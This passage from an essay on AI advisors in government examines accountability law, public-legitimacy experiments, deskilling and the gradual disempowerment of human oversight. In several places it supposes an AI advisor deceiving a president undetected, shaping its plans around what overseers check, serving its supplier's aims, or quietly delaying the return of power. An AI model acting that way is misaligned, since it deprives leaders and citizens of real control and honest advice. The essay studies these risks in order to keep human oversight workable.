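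EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's defence would have left a gap in that protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank couldn't have explained the score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Such decisions are forbidden unless an exception applies, for example if a law with suitable safeguards allows them.

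The ruling comes close to recognising real authority, since the Court considered what happened in practice as well as who signed the refusal. Banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score was low. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took this from the German court's account, so a later case could depend on how often a decision-maker follows the score. If a minister refused citizenship to nearly everyone whom an AI rated as a risk, the rating might count as the decision, and the applicants could demand an explanation of it.

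The Court set no numerical threshold for its test, which leaves room for evasion. The minister could approve one low-rated applicant in ten at random and argue that the rating was not decisive. Very good advice is also more likely to count as a decision than mediocre advice, because people follow it more often. That makes sense if the aim is to get the applicant an explanation, but the test would be a poor way to tell who is in charge. The rule protects individuals from decisions based on their personal data, so it wouldn't normally cover an AI's advice on a pension reform or a bridge inspection schedule.

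### The duty to have a human in charge

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

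This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. General policy advice to ministers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a cabinet's advisor could fall outside the duty even after it takes effect.

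Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks that requiring humans to oversee these algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he reviewed 41 policies and found two main problems. People mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, while frontline staff take the blame for failures. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, sees the same reassuring promise of human oversight becoming the default in American policy.

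Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this case democratically before the agency could go ahead. Robodebt would have had trouble passing, because comparing averaged incomes with a few hundred people's payslips would have exposed the problem.

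A cabinet AI advisor could face a similar requirement. The government might have to plant serious mistakes in a trial set of briefs and publish how many of them its ministers and their staff caught. If they caught two out of twenty, "ministers always decide" would be much less reassuring. The main difficulty is that suppliers replace their models often, so the evidence would soon be out of date. Article 14 would still be useful under Green's approach, since even well-tested overseers need a way to reject the output or stop the system.

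### Making someone answer

Governments could record each important recommendation, along with the leader's question, the AI's instructions and sources, and the model version. Agency laundering would then be riskier, because an inquiry could find the aide's instruction to support the data-centre subsidy. Written briefs helped the royal commission test what ministers said they had been told. Köbis and his co-authors note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. However, a leader who wants no evidence can use a private chatbot.

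Keeping records could also make leaders more deferential to the AI if nothing else changes. A minister who overrides the AI leaves its written warning for opponents to find, much like the radiologist whose AI had spotted the bleeding. Recording the minister's own view before they see the advice, and the evidence for any override, would offer some protection.

Parliament could also require ministers to give written reasons whether they follow the advice or override it. Writing reasons for thirty recommendations a week would take five hours at ten minutes each, so the rule should cover only major decisions. A larger problem is that the AI can write the reasons, or the minister can repeat its arguments, as most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. A minister's reasons should therefore be short and cover what the AI can't answer for, such as which aim the minister chose and which risk they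 accepted. Parliament could then have the minister answer questions in person, without the AI's help.

Naming a responsible person helps only if that person has enough power. Davies proposes that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they are able to change it. The bridge engineer with four minutes had a name on the form but could change almost nothing. A fairer division might look like this:

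| Who | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | The aim, the accepted risks and the decision | Time to delay it and a source of other options |
| Official who runs the AI advisor | The question, instructions and approved sources | Power to see and change them |
| Specialist who checks the advice | The facts they were asked to check | Enough time, and a way to report problems to parliament |
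| Supplier | Known faults and undisclosed changes | Access to reports of mistakes |

The minister still answers for the whole decision, including the choice of specialist and the time allowed for checking. Otherwise, the division would be another way to spread blame until nobody had much of it.

An AI advisor that is right 95% of the time would still make one or two mistakes in thirty recommendations a week. A parliament that punished ministers for every mistake would mostly teach them to protect themselves. It would do better to ask what the minister did with the information available. If the minister asked how a crack might go unnoticed for three years, had an engineer check the answer and published the risk, the collapse might be bad luck. But if a driver's report of the crack had been in the ministry for months and the minister had set up no way for such reports to reach anyone, the AI's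 good record would not excuse the minister.

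## Does the public accept decisions made with AI advice?

The public may reject a decision because an AI helped to make it, even if a minister answers to parliament for it. Perceived legitimacy is whether people accept a decision as rightly made, and they can be mistaken. Voters might accept a pension reform because they think the minister studied it, when the minister signed it unread. They might also reject a reform that the minister had checked line by line, because they dislike the use of AI.

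Surveys can measure only the perception. Political scientists usually divide it into three parts:

- Input legitimacy concerns who takes part, such as whether ordinary people can influence the decision.
- Throughput legitimacy concerns how the decision is made, such as whether the process is fair.
- Output legitimacy concerns the result, such as whether it meets its goals and whether people accept it.

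### Budgets and wind farms

Starke and Lünich's *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports an early experiment on political decisions. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read a short text about how the EU divides up its annual budget. One group read that EU politicians decided the budget, another that an AI system suggested it and politicians then passed it, and a third that the AI decided alone. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the resulting budget. The panel members were unpaid volunteers, and a larger share of them were university-educated than in the general population.

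Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked similar questions about where to build wind turbines. They surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. In one version, an AI proposed the sites using data that included local opinion, and in the other, a citizens' council did. A regional authority had to approve the sites in both.

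The table shows how far ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for the version without AI.

| | EU budget, AI alone | EU budget, AI advises | Wind farms, AI advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| The process is fair | −0.35 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| It will achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| I accept the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 | −0.06 |

People rated the AI lower on every measure when it decided alone. When it only advised, they thought citizens had less say, but the other differences were small enough to be chance. The existing EU process scored only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' say, so AI advice slightly lowered an already low rating. In the wind study, some of the gap may come from the citizens' council, which gives citizens an unusually visible role. Ordinary planning by officials might have scored no better than the AI. The study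 also doesn't show how people would react to a council that took AI advice, because it compares a council with an AI.

Respondents in the budget study rated the process almost as automated when politicians passed the AI's suggestion (4.2 out of 5) as when the AI decided alone (4.5), compared with 2.1 when politicians decided alone. But they accepted the AI-advised budget as readily as one that politicians had drawn up themselves.

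People are less favourable to AI in political decisions when asked about it in general than when asked about specific cases. Lünich and his co-authors cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured it. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a survey of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. People in both countries were cautious, but they supported AI that helps members of parliament more than AI that decides for them. The question about help described AI "supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions". This wording assumes that the advice is good, and support might have been lower without the word "better".

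### Does it matter how closely the human checks?

Giving a human the final say also restores acceptance in court. For *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm and kept the final say, even if the human barely examined its recommendation. According to an abstract of an earlier version from ACLE (2025), the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, some participants read about a thorough review by the judge and others about a brief one.

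The human judge closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overall pattern. Its 264 participants rated decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as those made by a human alone. Older results were more mixed. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones.

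Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) studied decisions by government agencies in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, and told participants much more about what the human does. They recruited 1,598 Americans from a website for paid online tasks and asked about police patrols, school admissions and refugee settlement. Each participant read about one of four procedures and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

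| Procedure | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Official always does their own analysis, and also sees the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Official usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People most liked the first procedure, in which the official checked the algorithm's advice, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. But they saw no clear difference in fairness between an official who usually relied on the algorithm and one who worked without it. They least liked having the algorithm decide alone. Expected accuracy doesn't explain this, so something else about having a human in charge mattered to them.

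The differences are modest. Thorough checking added 0.36 points compared with usually relying on the algorithm, and having an official who could override the algorithm added 0.20 compared with having nobody. The experiments varied how closely the human looked at the case but not how often the human rejected the advice, so we can't learn from them whether people would mind a minister who studies every recommendation and accepts them all.

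### Telling people about the AI

In a sense, all these experiments test disclosure, because the people who read about a purely human decision are in the same position as a public that doesn't know its government consulted an AI. By that measure, disclosing AI advice makes people feel that citizens have slightly less say but has little effect on whether they accept the result.

The public's reaction depends on what the government discloses about its use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment on tax, welfare and policing. Reading about AI's benefits in routine tasks raised people's trust in government, though they still felt less in control than when humans did the work. Other participants read about one of three drawbacks: government comes to depend on the AI, the AI's decisions are hard to contest, or they are hard to assess. This lowered their trust and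 raised their sense of having lost control to about 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for human officials.

This gives governments an incentive to announce the benefits of an AI advisor and say little about how much ministers depend on it. However, the experiment was about AI that carries out government tasks, and people might worry less about AI that only advises.

General reassurance about AI seems to have little effect on public acceptance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), another review, describes a Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI hardly changed people's trust or their support for a policy. Their existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI mattered more. But King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that factual information can shift opinion considerably. The researchers gave more than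 1,500 workers tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss", and asked them weeks later about AI in government decisions. Facts about the technology changed their views more than having worked for an AI, which made little difference.

Labeling an argument as AI-written doesn't seem to make people discount it. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, Hedrih (2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. A minister who used an AI's arguments in a speech might therefore lose little by admitting it.

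*Bridging the human-automation fairness gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 4,250 participants) found that giving reasons also made public decisions seem fairer, whether a human or a machine had decided. But if an AI writes the minister's reasons, a decision could seem fairer even though the minister decides no better than before.

None of these experiments included a political opposition. When South Korea's President Lee posted an answer from Gemini, his rivals soon responded with answers of their own. The experiments also didn't test how people react when a journalist reveals AI advice that a government had hidden. Such a revelation could do much more damage than announcing the advice in advance.

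### Unwelcome results and moral questions

People mostly judge a decision by whether they like the outcome. In the wind study, people who were one point more favourable to wind power were 0.88 points more accepting of the decision. Whether an AI or a council had proposed the sites made no detectable difference.

The public might still be angrier about the AI, and the study doesn't settle that. It did find that people's trust in AI made more difference to how fair they thought a decision was, and how readily they accepted it, when an AI had advised. The small average differences in the table may therefore hide some people who welcomed the AI and others who resented it. A government could have the support of the average citizen and still face a large group that rejects every decision made with AI advice.

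AI might help people accept decisions they disagree with if it lets them be heard. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experience of a policy issue, and a display shows these experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people who all saw decisions go against their preferences, using the display increased perceived legitimacy. The AI didn't recommend a policy, so its role differed from advising a minister. But the system addresses citizens' sense of having a say, the one part of legitimacy that AI advice lowered in the German experiments.

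There is less evidence about moral questions. The 2021 review reports that people considered humans fairer at tasks that need human skills, because they thought algorithms lacked intuition. In another study it covers, algorithms seemed fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice. Both findings compare humans with algorithms that decide alone. The court experiments, which kept a human in charge, suggest that people can accept AI advice on decisions with a serious moral element, since sentencing someone to prison is partly a moral judgment. But sentencing follows laws that a legislature has already passed. People might react differently if a health minister took AI advice on whether to allow assisted dying, where voters disagree about what is right.

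### A control that people assume

Most of these respondents learned that a human decides but not how often that human departs from the AI's advice, so they had to guess. One person might imagine a minister who sends back a third of the AI's proposals, and another a minister who signs everything. If most people imagine the first kind of minister but have the second, they accept the decisions because of a human check that nobody is carrying out.

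A more precise-looking question has the same problem. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which more than 60% of people would approve of a model that gave AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. But nobody can set an advisor's weight like that. The president who signs all thirty recommendations a week has all the formal authority, but the AI may have nearly all the influence, and people who approved of a 25% weight have not approved of that arrangement.

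Chen and colleagues warn that token human oversight could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate, which they call "human-washing". In courts, where judges often override algorithms, the public's impression of human oversight may be fairly accurate. But overrides don't always protect defendants. In one sentencing study described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Voters have no comparable figures for cabinets, so they can't correct a mistaken impression of oversight there.

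Participants who rated the third procedure in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment knew that the official usually relied on the algorithm, and they still gave it 4.84 out of 7, which is some evidence against this worry. Perhaps people would accept a minister who rarely overrides an AI if they believed the AI was good. The experiment on dependence, however, supports the worry. Researchers could test this by telling some people that the minister rejects one recommendation in three, and others one in a hundred. They should also vary the reason the minister agrees, since people may more readily forgive a minister who agrees because the advice is excellent than one who has no time to read it.

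It is also unclear how far these results apply to a superhuman advisor. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that acceptance of AI decisions had fallen between two surveys, but it told respondents to leave out "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence". A public that believed its government had such a system might trust the advice more but be less confident that the minister was deciding independently.

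### Someone to vote out

People may have a good reason to accept AI advice without asking how often the minister overrides it. Voters can remove a minister who makes bad decisions, even if an AI recommended them, but they can't vote out an AI. Pickering and colleagues argue that parliamentary decisions need a visible human chain of responsibility to constituents, as well as good results. If respondents care about this accountability, they may prefer a minister with an AI advisor to an AI alone without expecting the minister to reject its advice often. This would also explain why people in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment disliked the algorithm acting alone for reasons other than accuracy.

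Elections can't be the whole explanation, because a human final say also improved ratings for arbitrators, police officers and immigration officers, who don't usually stand for election. Some respondents may want a person they can appeal to or complain about, and others may feel that a human should decide about humans. In the budget experiment, people felt they had less say when politicians took AI advice, even though they could still vote for those politicians.

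Still, a minister who can lose office has a reason to care whether the advice is good, and voters are sensible to want that. To vote well, they also need to know what the minister did with the advice. If a bridge collapses, the minister may have ignored the AI's warning, or may have followed its recommendation and ignored an engineer's. Voters can't tell which if they hear only that the minister decided.

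## Does a power to refuse count if it is never used?

Voters may accept AI advice because a human can refuse it, so it matters whether that power still counts when the human always says yes. Imagine two presidents who each sign all thirty recommendations every week. One would send back a bad recommendation but hasn't received one yet, while the other would sign it. Only the first president is in control, even though their records are identical.

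On one view, a leader who always agrees with the advisor is still in control if they could and would refuse bad advice. A lifeguard who has rescued nobody all summer is still guarding the pool, provided they would notice a drowning swimmer and could reach them. On a stricter view, a veto is a formality if its holder doesn't understand the decisions they could block. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a president who can't recognise bad advice wouldn't refuse it, except by luck.

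### Who is at whose mercy?

Pettit's account of freedom gives a good reason to count a power that is never used. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) imagines someone whose doors are all open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will and never does. Pettit says the doorkeeper still has "standby" control, because the person gets through only with the doorkeeper's permission.

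By this reasoning, a president who could refuse any recommendation has standby control over the AI's plans. But Pettit also counts misleading people about their options as interfering with their choices. An AI that could mislead the president undetected therefore has a kind of standby control too, even if it has been honest for ten years. The president's control works only if the president knows when to refuse, and undetected deception could prevent that.

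Pettit's theory qualifies this in two ways. Only an agent can dominate someone, so if the AI has no will of its own, the president is dominated by whoever can steer it. Domination also comes in degrees and is weaker when interference would be difficult or dangerous. Auditors and rival advisors could therefore reduce the AI's power over the president even if they never caught it lying.

The president's contentment is weak evidence of control. Pettit repeats the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's objection that if freedom meant getting what you want, prisoners could free themselves by learning to enjoy prison. Similarly, a president who has come to want whatever the AI recommends will never feel overruled, but may still have no control.

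Unused powers often work because people expect them to be used. A parliament that hasn't removed a government for decades still influences ministers, who drop bills they expect it to reject. An AI might likewise drop plans that the president would reject, if its training rewarded it for getting plans accepted. But it would adjust only for flaws the president would notice. If the president always checked the costs and never the assumptions, the AI would estimate costs carefully but might not take the same care with its assumptions.

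### Tracking and tracing

Debates about autonomous weapons produced a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since the human might do nothing more than press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

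The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if either did. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. An AI advisor could similarly satisfy a president for years by recommending whatever is cheapest, if the president happened to want cheap policies, and nobody would notice until the president wanted something expensive.

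Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail with weapons. The programmers know the machine's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. An AI company and a cabinet could easily end up in the same position.

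Neither condition requires a human to approve each action, so a president who signs everything could still have meaningful control. But the humans whose reasons the system tracks may be its designers or legislators, and their aims may be bad. An advisor that faithfully served its supplier's aims could meet both conditions, and so be under human control, without being under the president's control.

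Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, who can override a plane's collision-avoidance system but have only seconds to decide. Pilots therefore have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. If they skip the check and later can't do what they ought to, they may be responsible for the result. A president has a similar duty to check an AI advisor before relying on it, while the government can still manage without it.

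### Whether skills survive disuse

Even a president who can judge the advice at first may lose that ability. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The clinics used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

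Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of examinations with the AI switched off in the three months after. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years of experience. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study and suspects that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause.

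The study compared different patients before and after, and the later ones were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The low detection rate with the AI on makes that more likely. Doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* They had found more without it a few months earlier, although 20 previous trials had found that such systems raise detection by about 8 points. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

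Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill built up over 28 years. They may simply have paid less attention on days without the AI. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as bad for a patient whose adenoma they missed.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. They analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without the AI, and weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this reassuring but noted that the study covered a single centre and that the system's developers were among the researchers.

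So it is unclear whether AI makes experienced doctors worse. These doctors had learned to work without AI before they got it, but a president elected in 2045 may never have written a budget unaided. Reviewing an AI's plans gives some practice in judging them but little in thinking of alternatives, and people can probably sound competent in a review long after they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. A good advisor also gives the president less reason to stay informed, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

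### Rivals and minutes

A leader who is able to check the advice may still lose too much by doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), like Branwen, predicts that competition will put those who keep close human oversight at a disadvantage, among states as well as companies. Suppose two countries are competing for a battery factory. One cabinet signs its AI's offer within the hour. The other spends two weeks checking its own AI's offer, and by then the factory has gone to the first country.

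The faster cabinet may have promised a tax break worth more than the factory. Two weeks of checking could be worth the risk of losing some factories if one AI offer in ten contains such a mistake, but probably not if only one in a thousand does. The pressure to stop checking therefore grows as the AI improves.

The number of decisions may be a bigger problem than rivalry. Suppose a president can spend ten hours a week on the AI's recommendations:

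| Recommendations a week | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 30 | 20 minutes |
| 300 | 2 minutes |
| 3,000 | 12 seconds |

Twenty minutes is enough to read a two-page brief and ask a few questions, but two minutes isn't enough even to read it. If twenty ministers with ten hours each divided 3,000 recommendations among themselves, they would have four minutes for each one.

Governments make thousands of decisions a week, and presidents have never read most of them. Officials did read them, and some had time to think about them. If AI agents replace those officials and the president reads only the thirty most important recommendations, humans will check almost none of the others.

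### When governments need people less

Kulveit and colleagues think human control depends on more than leaders' skill and time. They argue that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed human participation. States needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and runs the security forces, governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. No AI has to seize power for this to happen, since at each step the people involved would have good reasons to use AI a bit more.

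On this argument, a president's power to refuse could weaken even if the president's judgment stayed good. A refusal matters only if others carry it out, and a president can usually rely on voters, officials and soldiers in a dispute. If the government no longer needs any of them, the president has little except the legal right to refuse.

The oil comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. That suggests strong institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them. Pensioners are another partial counterexample, since most no longer work and none fight, but governments treat them fairly well because they vote. However, no state has yet stopped needing nearly all its people at once.

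Critics also question whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI, one that shares our aims, might increase people's effective control of their situation. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. Others add that people with trustworthy AI advisors could ask them how to avoid losing power. That would help only if people could still act on the advice. If the advice was to reform the whole government, for example, the people who benefited from the present arrangement would have to agree.

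Sorota (2025) argues in the Noema article *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that democracies already have a "paradigm of deference", in which people vote every few years while officials, regulators and experts make the daily decisions, and that AI fits easily into this system. Sorota describes a clerk who rarely overrides the machine, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because the clerk has forgotten how.

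This fairly describes how most citizens live, but it can also make AI advice seem less alarming. If voters can control experts they don't understand, a president might be able to control an AI in the same way. The comparison holds best where the experts have rivals who argue with them in public. Sorota also warns that people can lose the habits of self-government, as Soviet citizens did, who struggled to take part in open debate in the 1980s. But Soviet citizens had lived under repression, so their experience is poor evidence of how convenience affects people who are free to object.

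### Handing over trust, handing over decisions

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A government hands over trust when it has to rely on AI systems not to do it terrible harm, because they could if they chose to. Decisions are handed over when the AI decides in practice, even if a human still approves everything.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, has an example of the second kind. A committee of humans oversees a superhuman AI that has negotiated a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The AI would obey if the committee objected, but the members no longer object because doing so in the past only wasted time. Each time, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree.

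Kokotajlo's test for who rules in practice is to ask who an outsider would have to study to predict events. If a child king leaves everything to a trusted vizier, the king's word is still law, but an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. The test is useful, but it can mislead when an advisor serves the leader's aims. You could predict a driver's route by studying the satnav, but you would have to ask the driver where the car is going. Similarly, a president who sets the goals and lets an advisor decide how to reach them has handed over many decisions but kept the most important one.

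A government can hand over trust without handing over decisions. Kokotajlo expects powerful people to hand over trust too early, while the AI may still be dangerous, and decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. He also gives a reason for caution even with an honest and obedient AI. A charity's board would be wrong to leave everything to a chief executive who takes bigger risks than it would like, even if that person would never lie to it or resist dismissal.

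One reader of Kokotajlo's post called the terms slippery, because a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed over trust. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how many independent systems share the work. Another reader suggested a third category, "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes every decision but bases them all on an AI's briefings. A leader with a superhuman advisor is usually in this position, which can look exactly like being in control.

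### Could humans take the decisions back?

Some writers on AI safety think an AI might return power on its own. It might conclude that the handover was a mistake, finish the emergency task that justified the handover, or find that it couldn't do the next task safely. They therefore want governments to keep their human institutions running in the meantime. This would help only if the people in those institutions still knew how to govern, since a ministry can stay open even when nobody in it can prepare a budget.

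A leader could also take back power more easily from an AI that offered it. An AI that served someone else's ends could advise the leader every year to wait. The leader might not want the decisions back either, since making them again would mean more work and probably worse results for several years.

An article in Forethought's newsletter defends handing decisions to "philosophically reflective" AIs because they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly. It answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that continuing without a handover would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. Even if the AIs are right, that doesn't give them authority over people who reasonably disagree, as Estlund argued. People also have a practical reason to hesitate, since they can correct the AIs' mistakes only if they keep the ability to take the decisions back.

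### Keeping the refusal usable

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent lost skill. Experts called for it, along with monitoring, after the Polish study, The Decoder reported, but the doctors in both colonoscopy studies did regularly work without AI. Practice also leads to more mistakes if the AI is much better. With the 95% advisor and the 70% leader from the earlier arithmetic, one unaided decision a week would cause about 13 extra mistakes a year (0.25 × 52). The president's staff would risk fewer mistakes if they prepared a complete plan without the AI and then compared it with the AI's plan before anyone signed. They would have to come up with the options themselves, since reviewing doesn't exercise that skill.

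A government that planted mistakes in trial briefs before adopting an AI advisor could keep planting one a month in real briefs, withdrawing each before it took effect. Airports similarly use software that adds images of fake weapons to luggage scans. If the president's office caught nine of twelve in a year, its power to refuse would be real for mistakes of that kind. Someone other than the AI's supplier should write the mistakes, because a supplier has an interest in making them easy to catch. The main weakness is that people can plant only mistakes they can think of, and a superhuman advisor may make other kinds.

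With an expiry date, the AI's role would end by default after a year, say, unless the legislature renewed it. The Roman republic appointed dictators for at most six months, and for about three centuries they gave the power back. Later, Sulla and Caesar held the office without that limit. Renewal can also become a habit. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The legislature could therefore require the government to run without the AI for a week before each renewal. If payments stopped or no minister could explain the budget, everyone would find out while the AI was still available to help.

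Governments could also reserve some decisions for human judgment, such as starting a war or changing the election rules. This offers less protection if the AI still writes the intelligence summary used to decide whether to go to war, so each reserved area needs human analysts with their own sources. Those analysts may be worse than the AI, and in war their mistakes could kill people. It might be better to let the AI advise on war while a human checks its evidence separately, and to give it no part in deciding whether it is renewed, replaced or switched off. The legislature would otherwise be relying on the AI's advice about whether to keep it.
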